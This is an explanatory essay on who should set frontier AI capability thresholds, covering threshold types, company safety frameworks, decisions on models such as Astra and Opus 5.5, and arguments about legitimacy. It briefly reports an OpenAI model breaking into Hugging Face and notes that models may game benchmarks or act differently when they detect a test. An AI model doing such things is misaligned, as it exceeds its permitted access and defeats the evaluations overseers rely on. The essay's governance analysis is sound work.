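# Who Should Set AI Capability Thresholds: Developers, Regulators or the Public

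## What is a capability threshold, and which decisions go into setting one?

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model, fixed in advance, at which the model's developer must apply stated safeguards or halt. For example, if tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, the developer must put certain protections in place before it continues training the model or releases it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such "if-then commitments" as a key part of safety frameworks, the documents in which frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) publish their thresholds, tests and safeguards.

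Developers wrote the first capability thresholds for themselves. Critics object that a threshold also determines how much danger people outside the company face, and that a firm that profits from the technology should not decide this. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have since taken some of the choices involved in setting thresholds away from developers, and researchers have proposed giving others to panels of experts or ordinary citizens. Much of the disagreement depends on which choice people have in mind, because a company may know better than anyone what its model can do and still have no special claim to decide how many deaths are worth risking.

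### Four kinds of threshold

Capability thresholds are one of four kinds of limit in common use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of frontier developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesizing highly lethal and transmissible pathogens.

A risk threshold is a limit stated as the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) illustrates the term with a US aviation standard, under which the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold for AI might require that releasing a model not raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than a stated amount.

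A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) counts as posing "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The threshold is used to pick out models for scrutiny, but it is a poor guide to danger because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, a small model may have harmful abilities and a large one only benign ones.

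A red line is a capability or behaviour that people consider unacceptable whatever the safeguards. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which combined an expert survey with an open consultation, some members of the public gave the example of self-replication, meaning a system that makes working copies of itself. The idea has roots in the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban these weapons outright rather than try to manage them.

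Schuett and colleagues warn that "red line" has no universally accepted definition, and that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean an ability together with its matching safeguards, while others mean the ability alone. In 2024, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that works on the safety of frontier models, spoke of "red lines" where AI development would become unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". Under the survey's definitions, these are capability thresholds. The difference matters because a developer with good enough safeguards may cross a capability threshold but not a red line.

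### Why capabilities became the usual trigger

A risk threshold most directly addresses the harm people want to avoid, but the risk from frontier AI is hard to measure. Frontier AI has little accident history, may fail in new ways, and causes harm or good through complicated interactions with people and institutions. An estimate of the yearly deaths that one model will cause is therefore mostly guesswork. Capabilities are easier to measure. An evaluator can ask a model questions about virology, or give a task to two groups of volunteers, one with the model and one without, and compare their results. That comparison measures uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using the model.

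In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum called capability thresholds the most common type and defended them as a compromise, since capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers still mostly express acceptable risk in terms of capabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and reported that the field has no consensus on the state of the art in modelling AI risk.

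Not everyone accepts that AI is a special case. The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, brought people from the nuclear and aviation industries together with AI developers at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. According to an OECD blog post on the meeting, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This is a fair argument against waiting for a long accident record before setting a limit, but it does less to show how anyone would check a model against that limit. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large exercise of this kind, broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. As Jackson and colleagues explain, this method assumes that engineers can list most of the ways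 a system can fail, which they cannot do for a general-purpose model in open-ended use.

Capabilities are a convenient basis for thresholds, but Jackson and colleagues insist that a capability is a source of risk and not a risk in itself, because the harm also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well defended their targets are. Ziosi and colleagues add that once a threshold is no longer tied to a concrete scenario of harm, it becomes hard to say why it should trigger these safeguards rather than weaker or stronger ones. Such a threshold can be too strict or too lax, since the same ability may call for a halt when there are many capable attackers but for very little when there are none.

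### The seven decisions

Setting a capability threshold requires at least seven decisions, though often only one or two are published. The table lists the seven in logical order and shows what each would involve for a threshold on AI help with pathogens.

| Decision | What it asks in the pathogen case | Mainly fact or value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harms | Do only mass deaths count, or smaller and slower harms too? | Value |
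| 2. Tolerated risk | How much added chance of an attack may other people have to bear? | Value |
| 3. Threat model | By what steps could a person get from the model's advice to an outbreak? | Fact |
| 4. Capability level | How much help would push the risk past the tolerated amount? | Fact, once decisions 2 and 3 are made |
| 5. Test | Which result shows that the model gives that much help? | Fact, with a value choice about errors |
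| 6. Safeguards | Which protections bring the risk back down far enough? | Both |
| 7. Declaration | Whose word settles whether the model has crossed? | Value |

Evidence can show that a harm is plausible, but not that it deserves a threshold. Using capabilities as the trigger also narrows the list of harms before anyone has debated it. Ziosi and colleagues note that capability-based criteria are well suited to harms that show up in a model's performance but poorly suited to others, such as damage to fundamental rights. Participants at the Paris meeting warned of groupthink and observed that developers often set thresholds for the same few domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and models acting autonomously.

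The decision that other industries make most openly is how much risk to tolerate. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These figures reflect how much people care about the benefits of electricity, the cost of further precautions and the lives at stake, so no experiment could produce them. The OECD post cautions that a precise number can hide the value judgement behind it.

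Another decision is what to compare a model with. Many AI developers look at marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that the baselines differ: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. If each company compares its new model with the latest rival, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps rising.

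The threat model and the capability level should be set together, and both depend on how much risk is tolerated. One method, developed by Malcolm Murray and colleagues and described by Jackson and colleagues, splits a scenario into the frequency of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the size of the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups a year try to release a dangerous pathogen and each succeeds with probability 0.001. That gives 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. If society will tolerate one further attack a century, the model may at most double each group's chance of success, so the capability threshold should be set at the level of help that would double it. This calculation leaves aside the possibility that a model might also lead more groups to try.

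If a hundred groups are trying, the baseline is 0.1 attacks a year, and the same tolerated addition of 0.01 allows each group's chance to rise by only a tenth, from 0.001 to 0.0011. The capability threshold then has to fall a long way, even though nobody has changed their mind about acceptable risk. It would fall by the same amount if the number of groups stayed at ten and the tolerated addition dropped to 0.001 attacks a year. The main reason to keep these decisions separate is that a reader who sees only the published capability level cannot tell whether it reflects a belief about attackers or a preference about risk.

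Testing whether a model has met a threshold raises more technical problems. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, cites British government guidance that several observers with the same information should agree on the result. Existing thresholds are often too vague for that. "Meaningful uplift", a common phrase in biological thresholds, describes a real concern, but Jackson and colleagues complain that it isn't quantified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found one company that promised to measure its models' accuracy on public biology benchmarks without stating what accuracy would be worrying. Models also reach the top of benchmark scales, developers can game the benchmarks, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Even a good test makes mistakes, and choosing between more false alarms and more missed dangers is again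 a value judgment.

Deciding whether safeguards are adequate involves both a factual question and a judgment about risk. Testers can investigate how often a filter stops a determined user by attacking it. Whether that is often enough depends on how much risk is acceptable, and a company that has never stated how much risk it will tolerate has no standard for judging the result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks commonly call for a second assessment after the safeguards are in place, either an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe.

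The last decision is whether to declare that a model has crossed the threshold. This is a factual question, but the evidence will often be unclear, and then someone will have to make a judgement. Who that should be is a question of legitimacy, meaning the standing to make a decision that endangers or binds others. The Frontier Model Forum left open how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold. Schuett and colleagues asked their experts separately who should set thresholds and who should verify whether systems exceed them, and the two questions can have different answers.

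### The Seoul commitments

The main international text on company thresholds is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, according to the UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Under these voluntary commitments, each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

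Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, companies should define their thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". A home government is the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, so people elsewhere who would bear the same risk have no named representative. The commitment to seek input does not specify who picks the trusted actors or require a company to follow their advice. Under another paragraph, each company should explain "how, if at all" governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing risks and judging whether the company's framework is adequate.

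The text requires the companies to set thresholds but gives them very little guidance on the seven decisions involved. It covers only severe risks and requires that some level of risk be treated as intolerable, but it doesn't specify that level. A footnote lets companies define their thresholds in terms of capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which a model operates. The companies must also explain how they arrived at their thresholds, which at least lets outsiders criticise their reasoning.

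At the same summit, 27 nations and the EU announced that they intended to define thresholds themselves before the Paris meeting (*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When the experts met in Paris, they still considered it an open question what should happen after a model crosses a threshold. By November 2025, the list of signatories had grown to twenty companies, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of them had not published a safety framework.

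## How do developers set their thresholds today?

METR introduced the idea of a published safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve such frameworks. In the three oldest, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the company writes the thresholds, chooses the tests and announces the result. The three differ in how many people inside the company have to agree and in what part outsiders play.

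### Who drafts, approves and declares

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose any change to the thresholds. The board of directors approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that Anthropic created to protect its mission.

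Anthropic uses a different procedure to apply the thresholds. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report in which its experts discuss whether its models have crossed a threshold and how well the safeguards work. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, and tell the board and the Trust their decision. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk relative to other companies' models.

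The Trust also has indirect power over the chief executive because it can appoint four of the seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The founders effectively control the other three seats. The seven co-founders can dissolve the Trust if they all agree and a majority of the voting shareholders joins them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could do this to neutralise the trustees in a fight over a safety decision.

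Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements, but the company does not promise to act on them. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so an outside review is least certain when it would be most useful, which is when the company has wrongly decided that a model falls short. The Trust can fill this gap by requesting a review, a power it has had since April 2026.

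Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with this group and overseen by a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves open whether every determination goes to them.

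In April 2026, Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which added a governance section. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but called that section thin, and found that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. On its *Frontier Safety* page, the company promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate".

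The table sets these arrangements against the seven decisions.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harms | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves | The company, using five published criteria | The company |
| 2. Tolerated risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer weigh risk against benefit in each Risk Report | Management, when it decides whether safeguards suffice | The company |
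| 3. Threat model | Staff experts | The company | The company |
| 4. Capability level | As for decision 1; reworded three times in 2026 | The company; rewriting its framework since August 2026 | The company; latest version April 2026 |
| 5. Test | Staff experts, with outside testers "as appropriate" | Staff, with expert assessments | Staff, with outsiders "where required or appropriate" |
| 6. Safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The company |
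| 7. Declaration | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; outsiders may comment | Management; a board committee oversees | The company; it "aims" to tell governments of some findings |

Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers, and to decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. That would take those two decisions, and perhaps others, away from the companies.

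### Which words leave room for judgment

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, which concerns known weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The policy gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background, but whoever applies the threshold must still decide what counts as significant help and serious potential.

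The higher threshold, for novel weapons, applies to models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. In footnotes, Anthropic describes a team with, say, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, which would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. It suggests comparing against a world with only the AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline like this prevents the problem described earlier, where each model looks only slightly worse than the last. But an evaluator still has to judge whether the model could replace the specialist from design to release, and nobody can test that by actually developing and releasing a weapon.

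According to Help Net Security's paraphrase in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either independently discover unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems or plan and execute sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets "with little or no human guidance". For the first criterion, someone must decide which systems are secure enough to count and whether one discovery is enough, even if a tester can observe the discovery itself. In the second, "sophisticated", "well-protected" and "little" are all matters of degree.

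Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. If a model reaches one and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company says only that it "aims" to share information with the appropriate authorities (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company itself assesses whether the risk is unmitigated and material.

None of these wordings puts a number on the tolerated risk. Anthropic comes closest to describing it when it recommends that developers show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. In the previous section's example of ten groups, "significantly" could mean that each group's chance of success doubles or that it rises by a tenth. Anthropic does commit to explaining in each Risk Report why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. This makes the value judgment visible, but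 the company makes it anew each time, after the model exists, instead of setting a limit beforehand. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, similarly finds that the framework's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, based on internal evaluations from the previous few days and unspecified "expert assessments". Help Net Security reported that OpenAI called the assessment preliminary and had not yet classified the model. OpenAI nevertheless paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated testing environments,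 limits on network access and better protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In September OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

OpenAI acted before it had proof. "Cannot rule out" is a much easier standard to meet than "has reached", and a company that uses it accepts more false alarms in return for fewer missed dangers. OpenAI had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology. A company can choose differently for another model or danger.

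OpenAI promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before deployment. It offered them guidance for testing the riskier capabilities, but kept the final decision on classification under the framework. Outside evaluators could therefore provide evidence for or against the classification but could not change it themselves.

This finding was one reason OpenAI delayed some of its training and research. Later in August, the company announced that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at deployment, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Many Astra and cyber research projects also had to wait until they met the tougher standard. OpenAI was also responding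 to a July incident in which a different OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By November, the company had also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, or from staff use to public release.

### Anthropic's decisions on Opus 5.5 and on AI research

Anthropic calls its lower biological and chemical threshold CB-1 and its higher one CB-2. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic found that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Four months earlier, it had revised the wording of CB-2 "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026).

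For models that reach CB-1, Anthropic maintains ASL-3 protections. These include filters that block dangerous answers, controls on who may bypass the filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and measures against theft of the model. For CB-2, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting such threats early. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt much tighter security, enough to stop well-resourced attackers, but writes that it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone. The finding that Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2 therefore made less difference to the company's obligations than the two labels suggest.

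Anthropic also grades its own progress on these protections. One of its goals was to build an internal method that could find as many ways around its biological and chemical filters as all the participants in its public reward programme. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic compared an automated system with the results of reward programmes run between April and September, declared the goal complete on 6 October, and removed it from the roadmap two weeks later.

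Anthropic's policy did not require outside confirmation of either finding about Opus 5.5, because it makes outside review compulsory only for models that automate AI research. An error would matter more in the finding that the model had not reached CB-2, because a model that had reached it would go without the wider protections.

Outsiders did examine another of Anthropic's threshold decisions, the one on AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast as before and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power together make training 9 times as effective in a year, so doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one and make training 81 times as effective (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic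 revised the definition to clarify that a constant rate of progress does not count, even if the rate would have been far lower without AI. It conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

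METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But METR found it plausible that these models had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading a companion study by her colleagues. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed. The study's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to settle whether the threshold has been crossed, so the answer depends on who has the authority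 to interpret the evidence.

Readers cannot easily check METR's work either. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that this made checking harder, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Helping them go faster is a real danger if acceleration is the concern. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's account of the evidence and Anthropic's judgment about what to withhold.

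McCandlish promised a further report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish account of a *Financial Times* article, reported on 19 November that the company had activated part of the policy. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given six outside researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees.

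### How the companies changed their own rules

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed, regardless of what other developers did, "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a new model only if the model was far enough below the next thresholds, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a further assessment had been done.

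Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, replaced it with promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic will now delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay lasts until the company can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will also delay until its own protections match theirs. Anthropic decides whether either condition is met, and admits it will often lack the information to tell. Neither promise applies to a model that crosses only a biological threshold, even the higher one.

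Anthropic said it revised its safety pledge because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company also cited the lack of consensus on federal regulation.

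Observers disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone at the company pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but granted that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding. The blogger thezvi replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the commitments and that withdrawing them did harm even if they were never firm. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, favored honesty about constraints over commitments that a company would not keep, but raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse. All three assumed that Anthropic could make the change without anyone else's consent.

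The company had used this power before, on a smaller scale. In 2024 it found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. It also found that some tests were not designed to show the safety margin its policy required, and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. In the same revision, it turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing but does not automatically trigger stronger safeguards. In 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below.

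A company that writes its own rules can also tighten them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust a veto over the choice of outside reviewers, though no law or regulator required it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would no longer track persuasion as one of the framework's main risk categories. To be tracked, a capability must now pose a harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring harm to be measurable makes thresholds clearer, but it excludes dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model. In August 2026, when Astra was close to or past the Critical level, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again.

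The companies have also paused work when no threshold required it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models for research on their successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, described the training delay as a proactive step and not a response to a particular risk. Anthropic can end the pause whenever it chooses.

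## Why is it said that developers lack the standing to set thresholds?

A critic could welcome Anthropic's pause of November 2026 and still object that nobody outside the company had a say in it or could stop the company from ending it. This objection is about legitimacy, so it applies even to careful companies.

In 2025, Google reported that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that the company alone had decided how to determine the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. They argued that because the risks fall on everyone, companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, shares the concern. He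 wrote in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "Power does not regulate itself", and in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) he discussed the need to ensure that AI labs make decisions in the public interest.

The objection can be set out as an argument:

1. A capability threshold fixes how much risk people outside the company bear.
2. Those people have not consented to the risk and cannot opt out of it.
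3. The company that writes the threshold profits from a lenient one.
4. Therefore, the company needs authority from outside itself to write the threshold.

### Do the premises hold?

One company's threshold raises or lowers other people's risk but does not determine it alone, because the risk also depends on how many attackers there are, as the earlier example of pathogen attacks showed. The threshold also affects who gets the benefits, since one that is too strict may deprive people of useful medicine or software. This strengthens the critics' case, because outsiders can be harmed by a threshold that is too strict as well as by one that is too loose.

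In October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says AI Benefits Warrant Accepting Some Risks*. He would refuse a guarantee of no major hacks and no scams if it meant restricting access. Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things* adds that he did not accept "the really catastrophic risks". Capability thresholds mostly concern those risks, and ruling them out still means deciding how small a chance of catastrophe is acceptable. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replied that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice.

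The premise about consent is stronger. Users of a chatbot agree to its terms, but the victims of an attack that uses it may never have used it themselves. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren’t Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) describes Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and picked a group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, to help fix the flaws. By this account, Anthropic told policymakers and the public only after the plan was in place, and unauthorised users later gained access to the model anyway. A patient whose hospital runs on one of those operating systems had no contract with Anthropic and no practical way to avoid the risk.

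One reply is that citizens consent through their representatives. If Congress leaves thresholds to companies, voters can elect a different Congress. This is somewhat persuasive when a legislature has considered the question and chosen to delegate it, but inaction is much weaker evidence of consent. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans said they would support independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The argument also doesn't cover people in other countries, who face the same pathogen or cyberattack but can't vote in American elections.

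The premise about profit needs more revision. Companies do have reasons to be lenient. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* explains that a frontier model is enormously expensive to train and earns back much of that money in the few months after release, so a finding that delays the release can be very expensive. But a leading company may also gain from strict rules. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many views about AI safety are genuine, but that commercial considerations matter a great deal to companies facing cheaper rivals. The premise should therefore be that the company has a large financial stake in the answer, whether that stake favors leniency or strictness. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in one of the parties should step aside even if she would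 have ruled against it.

Fear of disaster gives companies a selfish reason to be careful. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American nuclear firms realised that one bad operator could destroy public confidence in all of them, and they began to inspect one another, according to the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). But a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $50 trillion of damage. If the company is worth $1 trillion, its expected loss is $1 billion (0.001 × $1 trillion), so the release looks profitable. The expected damage to everyone is $50 billion (0.001 × $50 trillion). The benefits to users might exceed that, but the company couldn't tell from its own profit calculation.

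Even with these amendments, the argument must also assume that nobody with a financial stake may impose such a risk on others without their consent unless someone with standing has authorised it. This is implausible as a rule for all risks, because every driver endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, and a society that required each pedestrian's consent would have no cars. Robert Nozick discussed the problem of risks imposed without consent in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). One common solution is to permit small risks and make whoever causes harm pay for it. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, points out in *Slippery slop* that product liability and negligence law already apply to AI companies. Liability works for a stolen database, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. The assumption is plausible for risks of harm too large to compensate,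 which are the risks that capability thresholds mostly address.

### Three sources of legitimacy

Political scientists have terms that separate the parts of this complaint. Fritz Scharpf, writing about European integration, distinguished "input" legitimacy, which a decision gets from the participation of the people it governs, from "output" legitimacy, which it gets from solving their problems well. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation. She summarizes input, output and throughput as government by, for and with the people, respectively.

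A developer-written threshold has very little input legitimacy, because the public does not choose the directors of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Companies could still ask people what risks they would accept, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes this in its grading. It gave one company 0% for how it defined the risk it would tolerate, having found no evidence that the company had consulted the public or sought regulators' views on acceptable risk.

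Developers have a mixed record on throughput, meaning the quality of their decision-making process. They publish their frameworks, often explain changes to them, and sometimes let outsiders publish disagreements, as METR did over Anthropic's threshold for AI research. The law did not require this much openness when they began. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) criticizes companies for setting thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification.

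Defenders might put more weight on results. No AI model is known to have caused mass deaths, and OpenAI treated Astra as critically dangerous before it had proof. But the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence. The first safety framework is about three years old, and even if the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 100 each year, three years would pass without one about 97% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, though far from a catastrophe, counts against the developers' record.

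Judging results also requires a standard. An engineer can show that she has built a good bridge because everyone agrees that it should not fall down, but people disagree about whether faster medical research justifies a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic. A company cannot claim that its threshold produces good results for the public until someone has found out what risks the public is prepared to accept, which is a matter of input. A better procedure cannot replace that input. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, calls throughput indispensable but no substitute for input or output.

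### Does knowing better give a right to decide?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He grants, for the sake of argument, that some political decisions are better than others and that a few people are better at recognising them, but he denies that this gives those people a right to rule. A nutritionist may know exactly what a family should eat without having any right to decide its meals.

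Estlund argues that the right does not follow because authority over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who the wise are, so no group can base its rule on its own claim to be wise. He still thinks competence matters, and defends democracy partly because it tends to reach better decisions than chance would. But he holds that competence can give authority only through a procedure that people can accept.

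Applied to thresholds, the argument means that understanding a model best doesn't entitle a company to decide how much danger is acceptable, even if its staff were also wiser than everyone else about danger. However, Estlund was writing about governments, which issue commands and expect people to obey. A company that sets a threshold exposes outsiders to a risk without commanding them. His argument therefore carries over only if exposing people to a grave risk needs the same kind of justification as giving them orders. There is a good case that it does, because people can at least disobey an order.

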